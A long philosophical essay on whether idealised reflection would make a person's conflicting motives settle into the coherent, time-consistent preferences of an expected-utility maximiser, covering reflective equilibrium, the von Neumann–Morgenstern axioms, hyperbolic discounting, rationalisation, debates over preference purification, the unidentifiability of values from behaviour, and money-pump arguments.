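# Whether long reflection makes human choices converge on those of a rational agent

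## The claim and the notions it uses

People often make inconsistent choices because they want things that conflict. According to one view in ethics and decision theory, this happens because their time and thought are limited. A person who could reflect for long enough, with good information and without the usual mistakes, would resolve the conflicts among her motives. Her choices would then match those of a rational agent, one whose preferences obey a short list of consistency rules and stay consistent over time. Opponents reply that some conflicts might survive any amount of reflection, or that reflection might resolve them in a way that depends on luck.

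Suppose a doctor is offered job A at a famous hospital, job B at a private clinic and job C at a village practice. When she compares A with B, she thinks of status and prefers A. When she compares B with C, she thinks of pay and prefers B. When she compares C with A, she thinks of time with her family and prefers C. None of these preferences looks foolish by itself, but together they form a cycle, so whichever job she takes, she will have turned down one she likes better. If the offers reach her one at a time and she keeps the one she prefers from each pair, she ends up with whichever job came last. For example, if they come in the order A, B, C, she keeps A over B and then takes C over A.

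People who trust long reflection expect her to get out of this circle. With time, she would decide how much status, pay and family matter relative to one another, and one job would rank highest. How likely this is depends partly on what reflection involves, and the standard philosophical account of reflection began in logic.

### Reflective equilibrium

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. His answer, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, was that rules and particular inferences justify each other. People amend a rule when it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle a virtuous one. The procedure can also correct bad habits, such as the gambler's fallacy, which an earlier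 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* mentions. Many people have bet on red because black has just come up five times, and they drop that inference once they see that it conflicts with rules of chance they accept everywhere else.

John Rawls named the method and made it prominent in ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his version, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments to one another until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. She starts from what Rawls called considered judgments. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a judgment is considered when the person had the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. This means that she was reasonably well informed, was not frightened or upset, and did not stand to gain from the answer.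 The last condition suits judgments about justice better than the choice of a career, where the person choosing always has a stake. For the doctor, then, a considered judgment has to be one she made when well informed and calm, which would exclude a liking for job A that she formed an hour after hearing of a rival's promotion.

Rawls would also leave out judgments that a person makes with hesitation. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects with a case in which two principles each give verdicts on the same ten situations. Someone agrees with all ten verdicts of principle P, though without much confidence, and with only one verdict of principle Q, but she is certain of that one. If she discards every hesitant judgment before she starts, Q wins, because no judgment supporting P is left. Knight concludes that people should weigh their judgments during reflection and not before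 it. That seems right, and it matters for the doctor, whose wish for time with her family may be the motive she is least sure how to defend.

How much she may revise depends on which kind of equilibrium she seeks. To reach a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit the judgments she already has and changes only the few that don't fit. The doctor might notice that most of her judgments about work fit the rule "family first, then status, then pay". If A and B would keep her away from home about equally, and C much less, the rule fits her preferences for C over A and for A over B, so she only has to give up her preference for B over C.

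To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about, say, what a person is or how societies work. She might conclude that status was never worth wanting, or leave medicine. Rawls thought the wide kind was the one that matters in moral philosophy, but he doubted that anyone could reach it, since nobody can examine every principle and argument. The claim about long reflection is therefore about idealised reflection, with more time, more information and more freedom from error than any actual person has.

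Philosophers also disagree about what may move a person from one step to the next. Michael DePaul, whose distinction Knight takes up, contrasts a conservative method with a radical one. Under the conservative method, a person revises only to remove conflicts among her judgments, and how strongly she held each one at the outset determines which she gives up, so a machine could perhaps do the work. Under the radical method, she may revise wherever reflection leads her, and experiences other than argument count too, such as seeing a film about lives unlike her own that corrects a bias in her upbringing. Knight defends the radical method because nobody should assume that she started with as much of the truth about morality as she will ever have. This is a good reason, but the method has a drawback. The doctor's result depends partly on what she happens to see, hear and read along the way, whereas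 under the conservative method her starting point more or less fixes where she ends.

According to the earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an equilibrium need not be stable, because a person may revise it when something new comes up in her thinking.

### The rational agent

The fit that makes a reflective equilibrium is fairly loose. A person's beliefs have to be consistent, and some of them have to support or explain others. Decision theorists have a more exact standard, and they apply it to preferences. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), X ≼ Y means that the agent finds Y at least as good as X. If X ≼ Y holds and Y ≼ X does not, she strictly prefers Y, or X ≺ Y. If both hold she is indifferent, or X ∼ Y. The expression {pX, (1−p)Y} stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. A rational agent's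 preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: she can compare any two options. For all X and Y, X ≼ Y or Y ≼ X.
- Transitivity: her comparisons chain together. If X ≼ Y and Y ≼ Z, then X ≼ Z.
- Continuity: some gamble between the worst and the best of three options is exactly as good to her as the middle one. If X ≼ Y ≼ Z, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that {pX, (1−p)Z} ∼ Y.
- Independence: mixing the same third thing into two options does not turn her preference round. If X ≼ Y, then for any Z and any p, {pX, (1−p)Z} ≼ {pY, (1−p)Z}.

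The doctor satisfies completeness, since she has a view on every pair of jobs, but she violates transitivity. She holds C ≺ B and B ≺ A, so transitivity requires C ≼ A, but she holds A ≺ C. The standard objection to such cyclic preferences is that a trader could charge her each time she went around the cycle, though each of the four axioms has critics and defenders.

Independence requires her to ignore any outcome that two options share when she chooses between them. Suppose two employers will each decide by the same coin toss. On tails, both would give her job B. On heads, one would give her A and the other C. Since she gets B on tails either way, she should apply to the employer who might give her C if she prefers C to A.

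John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 what these axioms amount to when they hold together. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that lottery L yields outcome O₁, and so on. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so if u represents her preferences, any other function that represents them has the form a·u + b, where a > 0.

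No such function exists for the doctor with her current preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). But if reflection leads her to rank C first, A second and B last, and she finds job A exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of C and a 1/4 chance of B, then setting u(B) = 0 and u(C) = 1 gives u(A) = 3/4. These values determine her attitude to other gambles over the three jobs. For instance, she would not swap A for an even chance of C or B, which is worth only 1/2. The values 1, 5 and 4 for B, C and A would represent her preferences equally well.

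The theorem guarantees only that a rational agent's preferences can be described as if she were maximising a sum. She need not calculate anything or want anything good. For example, a doctor whose main aim was to ruin a colleague could satisfy all four axioms.

The axioms concern preferences at a single moment, but the rational agent in the convergence claim must also be consistent over time. The usual example is Ulysses, who has to sail past the sirens and would most like to hear them unbound and then sail home. He foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay forever, which he now thinks is the worst outcome, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is hard to fault as a choice at the time, yet over the whole voyage he does worse by his own original ranking than a man who could have sailed past unbound. A fully rational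 agent would not need to be tied up, because when the moment came she would still prefer what she had planned, unless she had learned something new.

This condition can apply only to the state in which reflection ends, if it does end, because a person's preferences change while she reflects.

### Why the notion can be empty

So far nothing limits what can count as an outcome, and without a limit everyone is already a rational agent. We can assign utility to whole histories of behaviour, from a person's first choice to her last. For any rule of conduct, we can then give utility 1 to every history in which she follows the rule throughout and 0 to every other history, so that following the rule maximises expected utility. Suppose the doctor moves every few years from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, each time because she prefers the new job to the old one. She maximises expected utility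 under the function that gives 1 to histories in which she keeps repeating this cycle and 0 to all others.

We can also remove the circle with a smaller change of description, by treating "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different options, and likewise for the other jobs. The doctor's three comparisons then involve six options, each appearing only once, so the circle disappears even though nothing about her has changed. Critics object that if we may always redescribe options like this, expected utility theory is vacuous as a standard that a person could aspire to.

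The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to this result. Some philosophers accept it and treat the theory as a way to organise a description of what someone believes and wants, rather than as a test that people could pass or fail. This is a respectable use of the theory, but it undermines the claim about reflection, because reflection can't make choices more coherent if every pattern of behaviour is coherent from the start. Other philosophers restrict which descriptions are allowed. They may ask for the simplest account that fits a person's preferences as a whole reasonably well, or they may argue that an agent can reasonably care about only some differences between outcomes.

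The convergence claim needs a restriction of this second sort, fixed before anyone looks at the choices. Utility must attach to outcomes as the doctor herself would describe them, by their status, their pay, the time they leave for her family and whatever else she would offer as a reason. Each outcome must also keep the same utility whatever alternatives she turned down and however she reached it. Her circular choices are then a real inconsistency that reflection could correct.

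The line will not always be easy to draw. John Broome argues that if the alternatives affect how an agent perceives an option, the description of the option should include that effect. A doctor who would take the job at the famous hospital but feel ashamed every evening of having turned down the village practice has some claim to treat this as a different outcome from the same job without the shame. But the shame has to be her own reason, and it should affect her other choices too. If an observer can add such a reason afterwards to make her choices fit the axioms, everyone will again count as rational.

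### Four claims in the word "converge"

Reflection goes by steps, and each step starts from the judgments, principles and preferences that the last one left behind. A state that further reflection would leave unchanged is a fixed point. Someone who expects reflection to make human choices converge may have any of four claims in mind:

- Settling: the process reaches a fixed point, or comes ever closer to one.
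- Coherence: the settled state satisfies the axioms.
- Path independence: one person would reach the same settled state in whatever order she reflected.
- Agreement: different people would reach the same settled state.

A person's preferences can settle without becoming coherent. The doctor's rule was family first, then status, then pay. If she applies it strictly, no amount of status makes up for any loss of expected time with her family. She ranks C first, then A, then B, with no circle, and her principle fits her judgments, so she may see no reason to reflect further. Yet she violates continuity. Any gamble between C and B with some chance of C, however small, gives her more expected time at home than A does, so she prefers the gamble. With no chance of C, the gamble is just job B, which she likes less than A. No probability of C makes her indifferent between the gamble and A, so no utility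 function represents her preferences.

In the reverse case, a person's preferences never settle, so there is no settled state to be coherent. But they could still satisfy all four axioms at every moment. For example, the doctor might reason her way to the ranking A, B, C every winter and to C, A, B every summer, each time for reasons that strike her as better than the last. Her preferences would be coherent on any given day, but over the years she would be in a worse position than Ulysses, because he at least knew what to guard against.

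Settling and coherence together do not guarantee path independence. Suppose that the doctor comes to doubt whichever comparison she examines first and reverses it, which breaks the circle, and she stops there. If she starts with C and A, she gives up the preference based on family time, ranks the jobs A, B, C and goes to the famous hospital. If she starts with A and B, she gives up the one based on status, ranks them B, C, A and goes to the clinic. If she starts with B and C, she gives up the one based on pay and goes to the village. In all three cases she has a transitive ranking and no wish to revise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls granted that the course of reflection might itself affect where a person comes to rest, but he set the question aside. His critics have since argued that one person may move from one equilibrium to another while the relevant facts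 stay the same, or may have several open to her at once.

Path independence can also hold where coherence fails. The doctor might become convinced, whatever order she considered things in, that she should compare A and B by status, B and C by pay, and C and A by family. She would then end up with the same circular preferences whichever path she took.

Whether reflection leads one person to a stable choice is a separate question from whether it leads different people to agree. Two doctors might each have a choice they would reach whatever order they considered the arguments in, but one would choose the village and the other the clinic because they cared about different things from the start. Two doctors might also agree only because the same teacher took them through the same arguments in the same order, when a different order would have led both to choose differently. *Reflective equilibrium*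 (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) distinguishes convergence within a person from convergence between persons, and reports computer simulations by Andreas Freivogel in which the first was fairly common and the second much rarer. Rawls seems at first to have thought that everyone might reach a shared equilibrium. By *Political Liberalism* (1993) he had given up the idea, on the ground that people who reason freely about hard questions from different experience will go on reaching different views.

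Whether long reflection would give one person the choices of a rational agent depends on settling, coherence and path independence. It does not depend on agreement between people, since two people can both satisfy the axioms while wanting different things. Path independence matters because without it there would be no single answer to what a person would choose on reflection. A doctor whose ranking depended on where she began would still end up with preferences that obey the axioms, but if someone advised her to take the job that her reflective self would take, she still would not know which job to take.

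## Why human motives conflict, and whether a rational agent lies beneath them

Human motives conflict partly because of how they evolved. In the early 1990s the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that living things execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave. Natural selection spread dispositions that raised fitness where human ancestors lived, but they did not have to work out what would raise it, and neither do people today. People with a taste for sugar eat it because it is sweet. The taste was useful when sweet things were scarce and mostly ripe fruit, but people still have it in supermarkets, where it may make them ill.

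Hunger, fear, sexual desire, the wish for rank and attachment to one's children helped our ancestors with different problems. Each is a motivational adaptation, an evolved drive that pushes behaviour in its own direction without calculating what is best for the person overall. The drives could evolve without sharing a common scale. Selection acts on what an animal does, so a tendency to stop eating when a predator comes near can spread even if the animal has no internal measure of how much food a given risk is worth.

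However, selection should have produced fairly consistent trade-offs between motives that often conflicted, such as eating and avoiding danger. An animal cannot eat and flee at the same time, and one that kept switching between the two would waste energy and probably die. We have less reason to expect consistent trade-offs where the conflict is rare or recent, as in the choice between a famous hospital and a private clinic, which our ancestors never faced.

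Even a person with a common scale may weigh things on it differently from hour to hour. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars more often than workers who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The workers' hunger while choosing affected what they picked, even though a snack arriving a week later could not relieve it.

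### Rewards that are close in time

The psychiatrist George Ainslie traced another kind of conflict to the way people and other animals value delayed rewards. He argued that the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that, following a hyperbola:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how impatient she is. Suppose k is 1 per day, a steep rate that keeps the arithmetic easy. She must choose between 60 on day 10 and 100 on day 11. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the larger one 100/12, or about 8.3, so she prefers to wait for the 100. On day 10 the smaller reward is worth 60 and the larger one 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60.

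Her preference reversed without any new information, because the extra day lowers the value of the larger reward more when it is close. It takes a twelfth off that value as seen from day 0, but half as seen from day 10. On day 9 the two rewards are worth 30 and 33.3, so she still intends to wait, and she changes her mind only half a day before the smaller reward arrives. If k were 0.5, she would wait on day 10 as well, because the larger reward would then be worth 66.7.

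Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, the rewards are worth 20.9 and 31.4 on day 0, and 60 and 90 on day 10. The ratio between them never changes, so an exponential discounter never reverses her preference merely because time has passed. She can be very impatient and still meet the condition of consistency over time, which Ulysses failed.

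Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein (1981) found the reversal in pigeons. Birds that chose a small, early helping of food over a larger, later one switched to the larger one when the experimenters delayed both by the same amount. A person may take 60 today because she doubts that the 100 will ever arrive, which needn't be inconsistent. But many people who give in to a temptation have no such doubt, and had planned the day before to resist it.

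Ainslie also described a way people overcome these reversals. A person can treat today's choice as a sign of what she will do on later occasions, and so compare two series of rewards. Suppose she faces the same choice four times, every two days. When the first 60 is due, taking the smaller reward every time is worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6, about 100.6. Waiting every time is worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5, about 104.2, so she waits. With only three choices she would still take the smaller reward, but narrowly (92 against 91.7). She is as impatient as before, but she now sees herself as choosing between policies. This depends on her believing that she will keep to the policy of waiting, and one lapse may be enough to make her doubt it.

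The same formula produces both of her preferences. Most people favor the plan she made on day 0, perhaps because she held it longer and more calmly. They may be right, but that is a judgment about which preference should take priority, and the formula doesn't support it.

### Planning, instinct and habit

Conflict can also arise because people's choices don't all come from the same kind of mental process. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, separates planning from instincts, habits and social norms. A person plans by using her beliefs about what each action would lead to, and her desires for some outcomes over others, to pick the action with the highest expected value. This is close to a decision theorist's description of a rational agent. Instincts, habits and norms link a situation directly to an action, without going through beliefs and desires. For example, someone who habitually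 turns on the light when she enters a room may do it in a sleeping baby's room, although she knows what the switch does and wants the room dark.

Cushman argues that people have ways of passing information from one system to another, which he calls representational exchange. His main example is rationalisation, which psychologists usually treat as an error. A person who rationalises acts first, then invents beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and adopts them. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct. She looks for a reason, concludes that snakes are dangerous, and from then on believes it. The belief doesn't explain why she recoiled, since she didn't hold it at the time. But it is mostly true, and she can use it to plan.

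She could have explained her reaction in sillier ways, by supposing, for instance, that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman thinks that people avoid such conclusions because rationalisation approximates Bayesian inference:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Either belief would explain why she recoiled, so the first term on the right is about equal for both. The second term is how likely she thought each belief was beforehand. If she gave "snakes bite" a probability of 0.2 and "snakes shoot crossbows" a probability of one in a million, "snakes bite" is still about 200,000 times as likely after she recoils.

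Someone who rationalises her own behaviour can arrive at a belief that she can apply where instinct or custom gives no guidance. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants. Mothers follow the taboo mostly because it is the custom. A mother who rationalised her behaviour might conclude that the seafood is dangerous and work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to a sick relative either.

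People also construct desires this way, sometimes with less reason. Cushman reports an experiment by Sharot and colleagues (2010), who tricked participants into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Participants came to like a destination more when they thought they had chosen it. They had not actually made a choice, so they had nothing to learn from it about the destinations or themselves. In related experiments, people who had chosen between two things they valued about equally were later more likely to pick the same one again, so their preferences had changed and not only their descriptions of them. These studies show that a choice can break a near tie, not that it can overturn a strong preference.

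Cushman accepts that rationalisation can go wrong like this, and claims only that it improves biological fitness on average. A desire that improves fitness may still be bad for the person or conflict with her other desires. So representational exchange gives a planner more beliefs and desires to work with, but does not ensure that they are consistent. Cushman connects his theory with reflective equilibrium. This is slightly awkward for people who trust reflection, because someone who examines her desires will find some that her own past conduct produced. A doctor who took a hospital post because her classmates did may sincerely believe ten years later that she has always cared about status.

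### The inner rational agent

Many economists nevertheless write as if people already had coherent preferences. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose arranging choices so that people do better by their own standards, such as by putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. These conditions resemble those of idealised reflection. Critics use the term "preference purification" for economists' attempts to work out what a person would prefer under them.

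Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, and the shell distorts them on the way to action. But nobody has given a psychological explanation of how the inner agent reasons or where its preferences come from. One candidate for the inner agent is the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2, but Infante and colleagues see no obvious reason why it should be able to produce a full set of preferences by itself. It evolved later than fast, automatic thinking, and it seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. Cushman's account supports this doubt, since his planners take many of their desires from the other systems.

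Economists also lack a way to tell which choices are distorted. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), students given a coffee mug and asked to sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, since being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers didn't value it highly enough.

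To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect reasoning, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts determined which was better for him overall, he would work it out and choose accordingly. But they may not, since no one has shown that a correct formula exists for weighing health against pleasure. In that case SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is at the front and breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

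A defender could reply that a rational agent's preferences must be complete, so SuperReasoner has to rank cake against fruit. Infante and colleagues doubt that rationality requires this. If it does, they argue, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference where he has none, perhaps arbitrarily, and there is hardly any sense in which Joe had that preference all along. I don't see how a defender can answer this and still say that reflection discovers what Joe already preferred.

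Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who had been counted among the defenders of purification, replied in 2016 that purification needs no inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argued that an observer can infer from these ordinary facts that Joe would prefer fruit if he were free of certain flaws. The purified preference is a useful account of what matters most to Joe, and he can affirm or dispute it.

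Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that what Joe affirms depends on where he is. In front of the mirror, thinking about his waistline, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at the cake, he thinks that small pleasures matter too and that a person can follow his resolutions too strictly. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he would regret that. Hausman's account works only if Joe's judgment at the mirror has more authority than his judgment in the cafeteria. Joe's regrets cannot establish this, because he has them in both places.

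Economists could ask Joe which of his preferences he identifies with. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes collecting this kind of information to refine rankings of people's welfare. The information would help with someone who gives the same answer in every context. But Infante and colleagues point out that if Joe's view of what matters changes with the context, his view of his true self probably changes too.

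Hausman later gave up much of his position. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's approach commits them to an inner rational agent. People often construct their preferences at the moment of choice, so economists who claim to purify those preferences are inventing an ordering. Hausman still thinks cafeterias should put the fruit at the front, but now because fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse and health is good for most people. This is a sensible reason, but it no longer depends on what Joe would prefer after reflection.

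Hausman does leave room for corrections that reveal what a person already wanted. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She does not want to poison herself, so anyone who told her the truth would help her act on a preference she already has. Similarly, Infante and colleagues accept that customers make a mistake when they misread a complicated tariff and pay more for the same electricity. Reflection can uncover preferences in cases like these, where a person has a settled aim but is wrong about how to achieve it. When she has to weigh one aim against another, she may have no settled preference, and reflection then has to construct one.

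Some philosophers keep the idea of purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. They define these as the preferences a person would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her present ones. No process in her head needs to have produced them already. But several coherent sets can be equally close. For instance, the doctor's three ways of breaking her circle of preferences all change her views by the same amount, unless she holds one preference less firmly than the others.

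If reflection constructs preferences, those preferences could still be coherent. But an inner rational agent would have given each person a single endpoint for reflection. Without such an agent, we need a separate argument that a person would reach the same endpoint whatever path their reflection took.

### Telling values from errors

An observer cannot work out what Joe really values from his behaviour alone, however long they watch him. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018. They were asking whether a machine could learn what people want by observing them, but the result holds for any observer.

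The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* sets out the argument. A person's policy, π, is what he would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, describes his values, and a planner, p, describes how he turns values into actions, including any errors he makes on the way. A pair of planner and values fits the person if p(R) = π. Joe's policy is to take whatever is at the front, and at least two pairs fit it:

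| | Value of fruit | Value of cake | How Joe chooses | Fruit at the front | Cake at the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | 0 | Takes what is at the front | Takes fruit, correctly | Takes cake, an error |
| Second pair | 0 | 1 | Takes what is at the front | Takes fruit, an error | Takes cake, correctly |

Under the first pair, Joe wants fruit but chooses cake by mistake when it is prominent. Under the second, he wants cake but chooses fruit by mistake. He behaves identically in both cases, so we could not tell which pair is correct by observing him for longer. A third pair also fits, in which Joe values whatever is at the front and makes no errors. We can exclude it by requiring that values attach to outcomes as Joe would describe them, but we cannot use this requirement to choose between the first two.

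Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and an observer might do the same here. The post contains a short proof that this fails too. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Start with a plausible pair, whatever that is, for a real person. A short addition to its program computes her whole policy, and further short additions turn this into implausible pairs:

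- A fully rational person who values only acting as she in fact does.
- A person who values nothing in particular and follows the policy regardless.
- A person with the opposite of the plausible values, who chooses as if she had the plausible ones.

Each of these pairs is either simpler than the plausible pair or more complex by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the person is. So a preference for simplicity gives an observer no good reason to pick the plausible pair.

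The proof leaves out what an observer could learn from the wiring of a person's brain. Readers of the post objected that some agents do choose by predicting consequences and picking the one they score highest. In a chess program of this kind, the scores are part of the mechanism and a programmer can look them up. If human planning works similarly, neuroscientists might one day find desires that behaviour does not reveal. But they would also find hunger, habits and the pull of a prominent cake, and would still have to decide which of these are part of Joe's values and which are errors.

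The result means that nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether reflection has corrected an error or replaced a value. Suppose Joe thinks about his diet for a year and always takes the fruit afterwards. He may have wanted fruit all along and learned to ignore the display, or he may have had no such preference until he started thinking. His choices before and after fit both explanations. What he says about himself is also behaviour, so it helps only if we assume something about when he is reliable. It is reasonable to assume, as people often do, that a calm person judges better than a hungry one. But anyone who uses that assumption to show that reflection reveals Joe's true values has assumed much of what she set out to prove.

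The result does not imply that people have no values or that reflection cannot converge. Settling, coherence and path independence concern the states that Joe passes through as he reflects, and we could check all three without knowing what he valued at the start. Joe also does more than observe himself, since he can decide to give health more weight from now on, whatever he wanted before. But when he looks back at his conduct to learn what he wants, he faces the observer's problem, and on Cushman's account he gets an answer only by assuming that he acted rationally.

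## The argument that long reflection reconciles the motives

If people do not already have coherent preferences beneath their conflicting motives, reflection has to produce them. The argument that it would do so, given enough time, has four premises:

1. People can notice that their motives conflict, and they have attitudes about which motive should prevail.
2. A conflict they leave unresolved costs them something by their own standards.
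3. Reflection gives them ways to resolve such conflicts.
4. Over a long enough time, they resolve conflicts faster than new ones arise.

The conclusion is that a person who kept reflecting would make choices ever closer to those of a rational agent. This means that the person's choices would settle and become coherent, but not that they would end up the same whatever path the reflection took.

Economists have stated parts of this argument for over a century, and *Rationality as a Process* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2018) collects several examples. Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that a man who buys a food for the first time may buy too much, but will correct himself little by little until he buys exactly what he needs. He thought that a man who reasons badly about what he wants will also correct himself, and by repeating the reasoning "will end up making it completely logical". Lionel Robbins (1935)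 compared the process to arbitrage, in which traders buy where a price is low and sell where it is high until the gap closes. In his view, a person whose preferences are transitive has no such gaps left.

Pareto's shopper learns fast because he buys food all the time and soon sees what he has wasted. The doctor will choose a job perhaps five times in her life, so she has to correct most of her mistakes by thinking.

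### Attitudes towards one's own motives

In an essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described how people take sides among their own motives. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. If a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt says she has a second-order volition.

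Frankfurt contrasts two addicts who always give in to their craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. He may reason very well about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by his craving.

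A wanton would have no reason to start reflecting on his motives, but the doctor has one if she wants her attachment to her family, rather than her liking for status, to decide where she works. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people also seem to want their ethical views to be consistent, and treats this as a preference of a still higher order. Such a preference would give a person a reason to look for conflicts she hasn't yet noticed.

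But people can be as divided about which desires they want to have as they are about what to do. The doctor may want to be a devoted parent and also want to be an ambitious surgeon. Frankfurt accepts this, and adds that in theory a person can form desires about those desires, and so on without end. He thinks the doctor can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, after which questions about higher orders lose their point. Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn.

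If Watson is right, the doctor resolves her conflict by committing herself, not by forming a preference about her desires, and Frankfurt allows that people may commit themselves capriciously. Franklin and colleagues also note that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order desire. So premise 1 is true of most people, but they can't rely on their attitudes about their motives to resolve conflicts among those motives.

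### What an unresolved conflict costs

Suppose the doctor has a contract for job A, at the famous hospital. A recruitment agency knows her preferences and charges $200 for each exchange of contracts. She prefers C, the village practice, to A, so she pays $200 and takes C. She prefers B, the private clinic, to C, so she pays another $200 and takes B. She prefers A to B, so she pays $200 more to return to A. She now has the contract she started with and $600 less, and the agency can offer her the same exchanges again.

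Decision theorists call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a similar story, in which a dean takes $20 from a new professor at every change of contract. The agency can keep collecting its fee only if the doctor prefers each new job by enough to justify the fee, but if she has any real preference, she should be willing to pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one.

She can avoid being exploited if she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. If she held B by then, she would pay for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $600 in fees, and she would rather stop at C, having paid $200. Since she will stop there, she accepts the first offer and ends up in the village, in a job she prefers to the one she had. But she still prefers B to C and A to B, and she turned the clinic down only because she foresaw what she would do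 next.

She could also refuse to deal with the agency. This saves her $600 but leaves her in job A when she prefers C. If a friend at the village practice offers to swap jobs for free, she has to break her policy or turn down a job she likes better. Foresight and refusal both protect her money, but her preferences are still circular.

Even with foresight, she loses money if the offers are arranged differently. The agency first asks for $200 to leave her in job A and make no more offers. If she refuses, it will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she declines that, to swap A for C. She knows she would accept C at the last offer, so at the second she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the outset she is therefore choosing between B and A less $200, and she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three times.

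Earlier money pumps of this kind relied on the assumption that a person would go on choosing rationally, and trust herself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that assumption implausible. Paying at the outset avoids the problem because no choices follow the payment.

*Money-Pump Arguments* grants that the payment is sensible given the doctor's preferences, since she can't make her future self say no. But it faults the preferences themselves, because she can't count on herself to refuse as a result of their being circular. Some people still find the set-up too artificial. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the formal assumptions are very restrictive, though it does not conclude that circular preferences are acceptable.

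Hardly anyone will ever meet such an agency, so these arguments show only that the doctor's preferences could leave her worse off. She is more likely to move house twice for jobs she then leaves, or to spend years regretting whichever job she turned down.

How much people correct their inconsistencies may depend on how much they lose by them. Philip Wicksteed, in a 1910 work that Rizzo and Whitman discuss, described a person who lies cold for half the night with a blanket within reach. At each moment he minds the cold less than he would mind fetching the blanket, but if it gets cold enough, he fetches it. Wicksteed thought that people also reduce their other inconsistencies when they lose enough by them.

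Rizzo and Whitman see the same pattern in a study by Becker and Rubinstein (2011) of suicide bombings in Israel. After attacks on buses, occasional passengers, who bought tickets by the day, cut back their bus travel. The attacks had no effect on travel by people with monthly tickets, who had more to lose by staying away. Becker and Rubinstein conclude that regular passengers made more effort to overcome an exaggerated fear. This is suggestive, but the regular passengers had already paid for their journeys and may have had no other way to get to work. The study also concerns exaggerated fear, which a person can have without having circular preferences.

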